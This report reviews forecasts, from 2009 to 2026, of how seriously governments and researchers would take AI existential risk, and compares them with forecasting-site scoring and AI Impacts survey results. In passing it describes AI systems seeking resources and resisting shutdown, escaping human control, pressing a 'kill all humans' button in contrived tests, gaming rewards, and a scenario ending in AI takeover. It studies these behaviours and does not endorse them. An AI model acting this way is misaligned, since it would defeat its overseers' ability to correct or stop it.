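# Forecasts of how seriously institutions would take AI existential risk, and how they have turned out

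## What it means for an institution to take AI existential risk seriously

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces this worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity, through the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good in the 1950s and 1960s. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that people might build a machine far cleverer than themselves and mistakenly give it goals that lead it to destroy them.

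Since about 2009, people worried about existential risk from AI have also predicted whether governments, companies and scientific bodies would come to share their worry. Some made these predictions in passing in essays, while others posted them on public forecasting sites with a percentage and a closing date. They were predicting institutional attention, which is what such bodies say and do about a risk. This can differ from what individuals privately believe, as when a minister worries about AI but her ministry does nothing, or a ministry publishes a plan that none of its staff believe in.

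### The risk and its neighbours

The usual argument for the risk concerns "misaligned" systems, whose goals conflict with what their developers or users intend. Kasirzadeh sets out two theses behind it. One is that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. The other is that most goals give a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In Bostrom's illustration, a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips gets rid of people because they might stop it.

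Experts disagree about how likely a severe loss of control over AI is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts at the request of governments, names three conditions for one: systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities. Some of the experts it cites consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

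Definitions of existential risk also vary. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, counted any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Kasirzadeh uses a narrower version that covers only humanity. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion not completely clear and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. Nearly all versions require permanence, which is the important part for judging institutions. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

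Most of what institutions do about AI does not address existential risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (scams, cyberattacks, help with weapons), malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks (including job losses). According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, misuse, damage to public information and threats to critical systems are already more pronounced in real incidents than loss of control. A ministry could therefore employ hundreds of people on AI fraud, deepfakes and retraining schemes without anyone working on existential risk.

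A rise in public concern about AI in general is also weak evidence of concern about existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Attention to existential risk need not come at the expense of these other worries, though. The University of Zurich reports that a 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found people still alert to present harms after reading apocalyptic warnings.

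The line between existential risk and other AI risks is not always clear. Misuse of AI to design a pathogen would be an existential risk if the pathogen could kill everyone, but an official warning about "major public health risks" does not go that far. Most writers picture a single decisive catastrophe, but Kasirzadeh also proposes an "accumulative" path, in which many smaller harms weaken economies and political systems until a shock causes a collapse with no recovery. If she is right, an official who strengthens the power grid against AI-assisted attacks may be reducing existential risk even if they have never heard of it. This report counts a statement or measure as attention to existential risk only if the institution itself ties it to extinction or to a permanent loss of human control.

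That rule is awkward to apply because the phrase officials use most often is "loss of control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as the risks that arise when people can no longer dependably steer a model, change it or switch it off. That definition does not require a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

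*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) was written partly because definitions of loss of control differ so much. It proposes three degrees, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises by how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" has minor consequences that are easy to interrupt. "Bounded" loss of control has severe consequences that people can stop. "Strict" loss of control has severe and lasting consequences, and the *Playbook* gives human extinction as its example. Only the strict degree matches existential risk as defined above, so an official text that mentions "loss of control" without specifying the degree is weak evidence that an institution takes existential risk seriously.

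### Five levels of seriousness

Suppose that a mid-sized country has a Ministry of Technology. It could take the risk seriously to very different degrees.

| Level | What the ministry does |
|---|---|
| Mention | The minister remarks in a speech that some scientists fear AI could end the human race, then moves on to broadband. |
| Acknowledgement | The ministry publishes a risk assessment stating, in its own name, that extinction or permanent loss of control is a real possibility. |
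| Priority | The ministry lists the risk among its main aims for the year, and the minister takes it to cabinet ahead of other business. |
| Resources | The ministry hires forty specialists and gives them a budget to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. |
| Constraint | The ministry bans the training of the largest systems until they pass its tests, and accepts that a foreign investor will leave as a result. |

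This report uses the ordering to sort responses, and it is not an established scale. The levels are ranked roughly by how much they demand of an institution. A mention takes only a sentence, while a constraint means a binding rule or a real loss that the institution accepts because of the risk. The steps are not equal in size, and an institution need not climb them in order. A ministry might fund a testing team for years before any minister acknowledged the danger in public. A higher level is also not necessarily better, because if the risk turns out to be negligible, the ministry that drove away its investor made an expensive mistake.

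Motive matters most at the highest level of seriousness, constraint. A consumer protection law that requires AI companies to test their products does not count, even though it binds them as firmly as a law meant to reduce existential risk would.

A single document can fall at two levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that "some experts" give credence to outcomes as severe as the extinction of humanity, which is a mention because it attributes the view to others. Shortly afterwards, it states directly that loss of control is a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, which is closer to acknowledgement. But its writers had full discretion over the content, so the acknowledgement is theirs and does not commit any of the governments that requested the report.

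### Noticing, acting, and acting in time

"Governments will wake up to AI risk" could mean any of three predictions. The weakest is that institutions will notice the risk, which includes mentioning it, acknowledging it, and perhaps making it a priority. A stronger one is that they will act, by spending money or accepting constraints. The strongest is that their measures will be good enough and will be in place before the danger arrives.

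Much apparent disagreement comes from treating these as the same thing. Suppose the invented ministry publishes its risk assessment in 2027 and passes a weak law in 2029. An optimist who expected governments to notice the risk would be right, and a pessimist who expected them to do too little may also be right, so both could cite the ministry as evidence.

The chances that an institution notices a risk, acts on it, and acts adequately and in time can differ widely. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the ministry notices, a 50% chance that it acts if it notices, and a 50% chance that its action is adequate and timely if it acts. Assuming that it will not act on a risk it has not noticed, the chance of action is 40% and the chance of adequate, timely action is 20%. The same forecaster will sound hopeful or close to despair depending on whether someone quotes only the 80% or only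 the 20%.

Documents, budgets and statutes can settle the first two claims. Judging the third also requires a standard for what would have been enough, which depends on how large the risk is and when dangerous systems appear. Experts dispute both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Short of a catastrophe, observers in 2026 can show that an institution has acted, but rarely that it acted in time.

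### How forecasting sites settle and score predictions

Someone who makes a prediction in an essay can argue afterwards about what it meant. Forecasting sites try to prevent this. Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people forecast public events, attaches resolution criteria to each question. These are written conditions that decide how the question is settled, and the site likens them to a legal contract. Its guidance gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question and suggests asking instead what score the country will get in a named report on political freedom in 2050.

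On this subject, following that advice can mean asking a less interesting question. "Will the ministry take AI existential risk seriously by 2030?" is the interesting one, but two honest people could read the same record and answer it differently. "Will the ministry publish a document before 2030 that names AI as a possible cause of human extinction?" has a clear answer, but a single sentence in an annex would settle it as yes. The document is a proxy, something countable used in place of what one wants to know. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, from a rival forecasting site, acknowledges that the more exactly a question specifies the events that count, the more likely it is to miss the important thing happening in some other way.

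The community forecast combines the predictions of everyone who forecast a question. On Metaculus it is the median, or middle value, weighted towards recent predictions. In an example on the site, two people forecast 80% and 60%, so the community forecast is 70%. It falls to 60% when a third person forecasts 20%, and to 50% when the person at 60% withdraws. When a question has few forecasters, small movements can therefore happen without anyone changing their mind. In a prediction market, people instead buy and sell shares that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the probability.

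An ambiguous resolution is the closing of a forecasting question without a score because nobody could apply its criteria. Since April 2023 Metaculus has called such questions "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear and "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question fails to cover them. Here "ambiguous resolution" covers both. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* explains that the risk grows with the time span, because the news outlet or report meant to settle the question may no longer exist. Metaculus also warns of questions whose burden of proof tilts them towards "no". Questions about official attitudes seem prone to this, because a "yes" requires somebody to find evidence that a ministry's attitude changed.

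For questions that do resolve, the commonest measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that happened scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it did not happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Anyone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

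Under this formula, forecasters score best on average by stating the probabilities they believe. If each event in a set has a true 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% every time will average about 0.21, while one who rounds up to certainty will average a worse 0.30 or so. The meteorologist Brier (1950) designed the formula with this in mind, and wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster who used only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself".

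Brier scores from different sites may use different scales. Brier's original version, which GJ Open still uses, adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives the successful 70% forecast a score of 0.18. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community forecast on questions that resolved in 2021. If that is on the 0-to-1 scale, as is usual for yes-or-no questions, it is far better than always saying 50%. But the score covers every topic on the site, and skill at forecasting elections or unemployment may not carry over to forecasting what ministries will say about extinction.

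Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Brier checked 85 forecasts of rain and found that when forecasters put the chance at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Seeing such a pattern takes many settled questions. If a single event given a 70% chance doesn't happen, that is little evidence of poor calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see this three times in ten.

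All these scores measure how well a forecast matched what institutions did, not whether AI is dangerous. If the invented ministry bans large training runs in 2029, a forecaster who gave the ban a 90% chance scores 0.01, whether or not there was a catastrophe to avert. Someone could also be right that the risk is grave but badly wrong about how officials would respond to it.

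## What AI safety researchers expected before 2023

In *Elites and AI*, Luke Muehlhauser (2013) returned to a question he had recently asked readers of LessWrong, an online discussion forum. The question was whether the world's elite decision-makers would handle the creation of human-level AI "just fine" without special efforts by people already worried about it. His answer was "probably not". At the time, he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose stated mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact.

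He gave several reasons for concern. Intelligent people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and many who had believed human-level AI was close had not taken safety very seriously. Elites had also mishandled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. And AI might arrive suddenly, leaving little time to prepare.

Muehlhauser also wrote out an argument for hope. He did not endorse it, and he credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, another researcher in the field:

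1. If visible signs precede human-level AI, elites will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signs probably will precede it.
3. So elites will probably take safety measures.
4. If they do, they will handle the creation of AI just fine.

He supported the first premise by pointing to effective work on asteroids and the large sums spent on climate change. He added that selfish people also have a reason to prevent an AI disaster. For the second, he noted that performance in fields such as computer vision and speech recognition mostly improves smoothly, so observers should be able to watch AI approach human level.

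He took little comfort from the argument. He wrote that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and he expected whatever measures they took to fall short. He also saw a more than 10% chance that no visible signs would come. That figure still allows for signs in most cases, so his pessimism seems to rest mainly on how elites would respond to a warning, and a government noticing the risk does not prove him wrong.

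### Pessimists and optimists about elites

Muehlhauser and two interns then collected other people's opinions on the question. He warned that these were quotations they had happened to find and did not represent any particular group. The collection shows which positions people held in 2013, but not how common each one was.

Some of the quotations were also hard to interpret. Muehlhauser removed one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, after noticing that other readers had understood it differently. He kept a 2009 comment in which Yudkowsky answered "None" when asked what political system would make several squabbling AIs safer than a single well-designed one. Muehlhauser took this as extreme scepticism about political elites, but a commenter objected that competing AIs could be dangerous however well elites behaved.

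Wei Dai, a cryptographer, expected that some AI system would eventually become intelligent enough to escape control, even if AI advanced steadily and work on controlling it seemed to go well. Mainstream elites might scramble at the last minute to slow AI down and research ways of controlling it, but Dai was not sure they would, and he thought such an effort would "likely be too late to make a difference". Governments might therefore reach constraint, the highest of the five levels of seriousness, and still fail to keep AI under control.

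The economist James Miller described how governments could see the danger and rush ahead anyway. In his scenario, the United States and China can each build superhuman AI slowly or quickly. Going slowly makes a catastrophe less likely, but the first country to control such a system could shut down its rival's project. Each country may therefore rush whether it expects the other to go slowly or quickly, either to win or to avoid losing, even though both would be safer going slowly. Miller had similar worries about private companies. Another economist, Robin Hanson, replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, but did not explain why.

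Others disagreed about what nuclear weapons showed. The philosopher Ken Taylor argued that nuclear technology emerged in wartime, when people were unlikely to use it well, and that superhuman AI would also emerge in a world that makes a mess of everything. Anna Salamon of MIRI answered that a country could have profited from getting the bomb first, whereas nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone. That gives people a strong incentive to solve the problem together. But the incentive only works if they believe the danger is real, and the racing governments Miller described accept some danger for the chance of winning.

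Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was optimistic. He predicted that elites would handle AI risk as well as possible, given human limitations and the inherent risk. He observed that countries had used only two nuclear weapons, although more than 10,000 existed. He also thought that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational, and so the most likely to notice AI risk and work against it, and that awareness of the danger was growing as information spread. His prediction is very hard to refute, because a defender could blame any failure on human limitations.

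MIRI later asked Sinick to study how policy-makers had handled comparable problems, and promised in advance to publish its whole email exchange with him. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* summarised the initial findings in September 2013. The historical evidence was limited. Geomagnetic storms posed too small a threat to compare with AI, the eradication of smallpox was only somewhat similar, and Sinick had looked only briefly at cyberwarfare, the Cuban missile crisis and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer.

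The most detailed hopeful forecast in Muehlhauser's collection came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In his main scenario, it becomes fairly clear some time in advance, "perhaps years", that AI will soon be able to compete with people at most work. Governments and researchers grow more concerned about safety, and people study the dangers both in public and inside governments. Christiano expected people to solve the control problem gradually, because they would face slightly easier problems with slightly lower stakes before each hard one. Developers would also have economic incentives to fix systems they could not control well. He described ways this could go wrong as well.

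Dai and Christiano both thought governments might become alarmed before the decisive moment, but they disagreed about how early this would happen and whether it would help. One would therefore need to know how far away the danger was to tell which forecast a new law to restrain dangerous AI supported.

### Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument

Christiano's scenario requires people to recognise that the critical period is close. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people would never recognise this together. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted the essay's conclusion that people who do not act while they are still uncertain will, at best, act "too late to help much".

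The argument starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled in a questionnaire in a room that was slowly filling with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

Yudkowsky explains this by embarrassment. Nobody wants to look frightened, so each person stays calm while checking the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm gets people to leave by creating common knowledge: everybody knows there is a reason to leave, and knows that everybody else knows it too. This works even though, in his view, an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door.

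He then argues that the signs of approaching AGI will always be ambiguous. Major inventions often look decades away shortly before they arrive, even to the people who make them. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. On this argument, people further from the leading project will be even more surprised, because progress depends on what the best-informed people know.

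Researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels. But frontier researchers always work on whatever is difficult at the time, so their work will feel hard until AGI arrives, even as their tools improve quickly. Yudkowsky estimated that a single computer science graduate in 2017 could do in a week almost anything the whole neural-network field could do five years earlier.

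Yudkowsky doubted that confident predictions of distant AGI came from any real model of progress. At one conference, he asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two replied. One task they named was scoring 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, a surprising advance brought the best score closer to that range, but it was still below it when Yudkowsky wrote. This anecdote about one panel shows that these experts were hesitant about specifics, but not that they had no model at all.

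People can disagree about what even a dramatic AI milestone shows. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers mostly learned that chess does not require general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, relied on more general methods, but he admitted that nobody knew whether such a victory meant AGI was ten years away.

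From all this Yudkowsky drew several predictions:

- Nothing short of a working AGI will be a sign that everybody recognises and agrees on.
- Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive will stay roughly as it was in 2017 until very near the end.
- Heads of major AI research groups will still be writing articles against worrying about the destruction of all life when AGI is almost complete.
- Any general panic will come from bad reasoning and focus on relatively trivial dangers.

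Most of the essay addresses researchers who want to postpone safety work, but one passage, on what Yudkowsky calls "the law of continued failure", applies directly to institutions. Yudkowsky argues that a country careless enough to protect its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords will not become competent after a leak exposes a hundred million of them. By the same reasoning, authorities that respond foolishly to AI risk today will, by default, respond foolishly after a warning. This claim is separate from the one about fire alarms, because a government could recognise the danger at once and still respond badly.

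Yudkowsky's confidence may come partly from an older picture of how AGI would arrive. Debating Hanson in 2011, he described a small team working on "a brain in a box in a basement" until its AI is clever enough to reprogram itself. He expected the AI to then become vastly more intelligent within weeks or hours, a process often called a takeoff. In that scenario, institutions would see almost no sign of it beforehand.

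The 2017 essay still gives significant weight to the possibility of an AGI project as secret as the one that built the atomic bomb. But it also describes a scenario in which a flood of unnerving research papers leads even sceptics to say AGI might be 15 years off. The fire-alarm argument can hold without a sudden takeoff, because it requires only that people disagree about what the signs mean, but the argument that institutions would have no time to respond is much weaker without one.

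### Grace's reply

In September 2021, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replied to Yudkowsky with a long essay, *Beyond fire alarms*. She tentatively accepted that embarrassment suppresses caution, but doubted that people need an alarm to overcome that embarrassment. She also didn't think real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. A fire at a Woolworths store in 1979 killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had been unwilling to leave before finishing their meals.

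She thinks alarms often get people outside for other reasons. Some wake people who were asleep. Students in a university dormitory leave partly to avoid a dispute with the campus police, and that excuse lets them be cautious without admitting fear.

Grace then looked for alarms in the history of other risks and found few clear examples. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted national bans on CFCs, but smaller groups had already been worried enough to investigate. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, began with a few scientists and grew despite opposition from their colleagues. Even the bombing of Hiroshima does not seem to have made it clear to everyone what to do, since Japan had not surrendered three days later.

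In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace concluded that concern usually builds over time. As evidence accumulates, a few people risk looking foolish by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to join them. Embarrassment slows this process but does not stop it. She admitted that the process did not look "obviously up to the challenge" of AI. Later in the piece, she looked for broader causes of inaction in groups, several of which would also make people less cautious when others are watching.

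Grace's historical cases show that societies can act without a single decisive moment. But she assembled them quickly, partly from Wikipedia, and dangers that drew concern are easier to recall than ones that everybody ignored. The list therefore cannot show how often gradual responses work, or how often they work in time.

Grace's most practical observation is that people build fire alarms. They can decide long before a fire how much smoke will set off the siren, without looking frightened. Grace suggested, not very seriously, that when a system called GPT-7 appears, alarms could sound in every building until responsible authorities had checked that it was safe. A government could similarly decide in advance which AI capabilities will trigger which restrictions. Yudkowsky's argument is weaker against this kind of alarm, which needs only an authority willing to enforce it.

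Neither Yudkowsky nor Grace predicted a universally accepted sign of AGI, though Grace called herself agnostic about whether one would come. Yudkowsky expected people to remain in much the same uncertainty in the years before AGI, while Grace expected the evidence and the public discussion to keep developing. A steady rise in institutional attention without any single cause would support Grace's view. It would not refute Yudkowsky outright, because his prediction was mainly about whether people would agree on when AGI will arrive.

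### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

In *What 2026 looks like*, published a month before Grace's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) tried to describe the next five years in detail. At the time, he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. He wrote the most plausible version of 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, and did the same for each following year. He fully expected reality to diverge quickly from the story.

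*What 2026 looks like* is mostly about technology, but it also makes some predictions about attention to risk. It predicted that the community already worried about AI would grow more worried in 2023, with almost half expecting a point of no return by 2030. In 2024, AI systems would make obvious mistakes that developers would easily correct. There would be no clear "warning shots", meaning incidents short of catastrophe that might change minds about larger risks, because the systems would not deceive people cleverly.

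In the story's 2025, researchers find that some AI systems will press a "kill all humans" button in contrived tests. The press covers this, but people are not shocked, because other tests produce the opposite behaviour and anyone can pick the result they like. By 2026 various countries have patchy and often poorly enforced rules against AI propaganda. The United States and many other Western governments are gridlocked, because their politicians were shaped by the same polarised, propaganda-filled internet as everyone else.

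No government in the story acts because of existential risk. The rules on propaganda address a different problem, and the controls on chip exports are part of a contest between the United States and China. Kokotajlo never says that governments would ignore the risk, and a short story leaves out a great deal, so the omission may not be a prediction. In a comment written after the release of ChatGPT, he said that his unfinished draft of the next chapter, for 2027, ended in an AI takeover, so whatever governments did in that version was not enough to prevent one.

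Other people have graded the story favourably. Jonny Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, checked 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. His yearly counts add up to 19 correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 wrong, although he gives totals of 8 and 6 for the last two categories. He marked 7 of 9 predictions fully correct for 2022 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* went further and said that Kokotajlo had got it all right, but then conceded several errors. For instance, his story had the United States restricting chip exports in 2024, but it did so in late 2022. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, was not a neutral judge, because he had worked with Kokotajlo on a newer scenario, *AI 2027*.

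In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo to go through his own story. Kokotajlo said that reality had turned out closer to it than he expected, and that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories and underestimated how many people would use chatbots.

Kokotajlo was most wrong about propaganda. In his story, AI-driven persuasion and censorship split the internet into separate ideological territories, which did not happen. He usually explains this by saying that governments, companies and political parties were slower to use AI for such purposes than he had feared. He told Collier that he was no longer sure of that explanation, and that the effect might be large but hidden. If the explanation is right, he expected institutions to adapt to AI faster than they did, at least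 when they stood to gain from it.

Collier agreed that researchers had spent much of 2025 arguing over confusing results from tests designed to tempt AI systems into treachery. But the interview does not cover whether the predictions of patchy regulation and gridlocked governments came true, and Spicer's list stops before the year in which they appear. Kokotajlo's good record is therefore mainly on technology, and is only weak evidence that he can predict governments.

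### Which predictions can be scored

Almost none of these writers gave a probability for a claim about institutions, and none wrote resolution criteria. Muehlhauser's "more than 10%" was about visible signs of AI, not what elites would do about them. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a phrase like "probably not", so the best available check is whether events went in the direction the writer expected.

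Claims about timing are the hardest to check. Dai's "last-minute" and Christiano's "perhaps years" both refer to the time before the arrival of AI that could escape human control or compete with people at most work, so nobody can check them until the date of that arrival is known. The table marks a claim as scoreable if evidence up to the end of 2026 could clearly support or contradict it.

| Writer | Noticing | Acting | Acting in time |
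|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser, 2013 | Visible signs of AI may not come. Partly scoreable. | Elites often fail to act despite warning. Scoreable. | Their measures will probably fall short. Not yet scoreable. |
| Dai, 2013 | Elites may become alarmed at the last minute. Alarm scoreable, timing not yet. | They may try to slow AI and research control. Scoreable. | Probably too late. Not yet scoreable. |
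| Sinick, 2013 | The danger will become more salient. Scoreable. | Elites will work to prevent it. Scoreable. | They will do as well as human limitations allow. Not scoreable. |
| Christiano, 2013 | Governments grow concerned, perhaps years ahead. Concern scoreable, lead time not yet. | Governments study the dangers and researchers move to relevant work. Scoreable. | Control keeps pace with capability. Not yet scoreable. |
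| Yudkowsky, 2017 | No sign before AGI that everyone accepts. Such a sign would refute this, but only AGI can confirm it. | Authorities that respond badly now will do so after a warning. Partly scoreable, given a standard for "badly". | People who wait for agreement will act too late. Not yet scoreable. |
| Grace, 2021 | Concern rises gradually without an alarm. Scoreable. | Action rises too, but more slowly than it should. Rise scoreable, shortfall disputed. | No firm prediction. |
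| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Alarming test results in 2025 do not shock people. Scoreable. | Patchy propaganda rules and gridlocked governments by 2026. Scoreable, but not about existential risk. | AI takeover in 2027, in the unfinished draft. Scoreable after 2027. |

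## Whether AI researchers and scientific bodies came to agree

In July 2020, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, put probabilities on when a majority of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns, a kind of claim that earlier writers had mostly left vague. Ought, an organisation studying how people might delegate their reasoning to others, built a competition on LessWrong around the question. Shah spent about 30 minutes on a first forecast. Readers then competed for two $200 prizes, one for changing his mind and one for predicting what he would think after reading all the comments.

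Shah chose the question because he thought companies and governments would follow prominent researchers. A company uses a safer but more expensive technique only if its leaders think it necessary, and its senior researchers influence those leaders. Governments will probably defer to prestigious experts when deciding whether to regulate. If he was right, researchers' opinions are an early sign of how institutions will behave.

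### The imagined interviews

Shah imagined talking every year to the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most-cited in academia. After each conversation he would answer three questions about the researcher:

1. Is their work related to AGI?
2. Do they broadly understand the main concerns of people who work on AI safety?
3. Do they agree that at least one of those concerns is unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until someone solves it?

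A researcher would have needed to understand three ideas to pass the second question in 2020. The first was reward gaming, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The second was instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with almost any goal would seek resources and resist shutdown. The third was the difficulty of getting a system to learn what people value.

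Shah was forecasting when this fraction would reach 0.5:

(researchers with a yes on all three questions) ÷ (researchers with a yes on the first)

Suppose that 800 of the 2,000 do work related to AGI. Of those, 300 understand the concerns, and 240 of the 300 also pass the third question. The fraction is 240 ÷ 800, or 0.3, which is short of a majority even though 80% of the researchers who understand the concerns share them. If that share stayed at 80%, 500 of the 800 would have to understand the concerns for the fraction to reach 0.5. A researcher who has never heard of the concerns lowers the fraction as much as one who has studied and rejected them.

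### Shah's forecast and the objections to it

Shah thought it very unlikely that a majority already existed. His median estimate for AI with roughly human-level reasoning was 20 years away. He expected a significant warning shot, an excellent paper or a series of such things a few years before that, after which concern would take 1 to 10 years to spread from influential researchers to the rest of the field. The two intervals roughly cancel out, so he placed the majority about 20 years away too, if it came at all. As evidence that ideas can spread quickly, he cited the influence of the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and how quickly fairness and bias became mainstream topics, though he would have liked more examples.

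He gave a 25% chance that the majority would never come. About 10 points of this covered a world with no significant warning shot before superintelligent AI, for instance because AI improved too suddenly. The other 15 covered researchers who ignored the warning or took too long to agree. He added another 10% or so for delays past 2100. His prior, meaning his forecast before he read any comments, was therefore:

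| When the fraction reaches 0.5 | Shah's prior |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years | about 35% |
| From then until 2100 | about 30% |
| After 2100 or never | about 35% |

Under Shah's rules, "never" includes a world where superintelligent AI kills everyone before researchers agree, but also one where it turns out perfectly benevolent and everybody realises there was nothing to fear, so the last row is not a forecast of catastrophe.

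Several commenters thought a majority might already agree. One cited a survey of 72 people who had attended AGI workshops, 36% of whom expected human-level AI to be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Shah gave this little weight because he thought many people favor caution with any important technology and will say that AGI might be bad without much understanding of why.

Another commenter went through the 20 most-cited AI researchers, judged that about nine were relevant, and guessed that seven of the nine would agree. But the commenter had misread the formula and excluded from the denominator everyone who did not understand the concerns. The corrected estimate was about 33%.

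Ethan Perez argued that Shah was too optimistic. In his experience, researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, often agreed with safety concerns because they saw systems game their rewards, but researchers working on language had almost no understanding of them. He looked through the 100 most-cited language researchers and recognised one who was probably sympathetic. Perez wanted to move the whole forecast about five years later. Shah accepted the point for the next 5 to 10 years, but expected safety arguments to reach the right fields once it became clearer which fields would lead to AGI.

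One commenter asked what counted as "building superintelligent AGI" in the third question, since almost nobody working on AGI would agree to stop if it included basic theory, but well over half probably agreed already if it meant only the last stage of training a finished system. Shah said he meant something like the last stage. This makes the third question quite easy to pass, because researchers who think AGI is distant can agree to solve the problems first without changing their current work. Shah agreed with commenters that understanding was the bigger obstacle.

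In his final forecast, Shah raised the chance that a majority already existed from 0.1% to 3%, and conceded that 0.1% had been far too confident. He also raised the chance of "after 2100 or never" from 35% to 40%. Ought described the new forecast as slightly more optimistic and more uncertain. Perez, who had expected only a small change, made the closest prediction.

Shah's forecast is still hard to score. If his 35% for the first 20 years were spread evenly, it would imply about an 11% chance of the event by the end of 2026, and he thought the chance was lower because consensus takes time to build. If the event clearly hasn't happened by then, his Brier score would be about 0.01, but most forecasts that put the event far in the future would score about the same.

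### What the AI Impacts surveys found

Nobody is known to have run Shah's interviews. The best substitute is a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times with almost the same questions. The first two editions went to authors from two leading conferences, and the later ones went to authors from six conferences and journals.

| Survey taken in | Responses analysed | Response rate | Median chance of an extinction-level outcome | Want more priority for safety research |
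|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 47% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 72% |

The extinction column combines answers to two questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the chance researchers gave in 2016 that human-level AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the example. The later rows use a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the definition of existential risk used here.

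AI Impacts published the newest results in September 2026, about 21 months after collecting them. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the main extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%. The doubling overstates the change, because people answer such questions in round numbers and the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their answers. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

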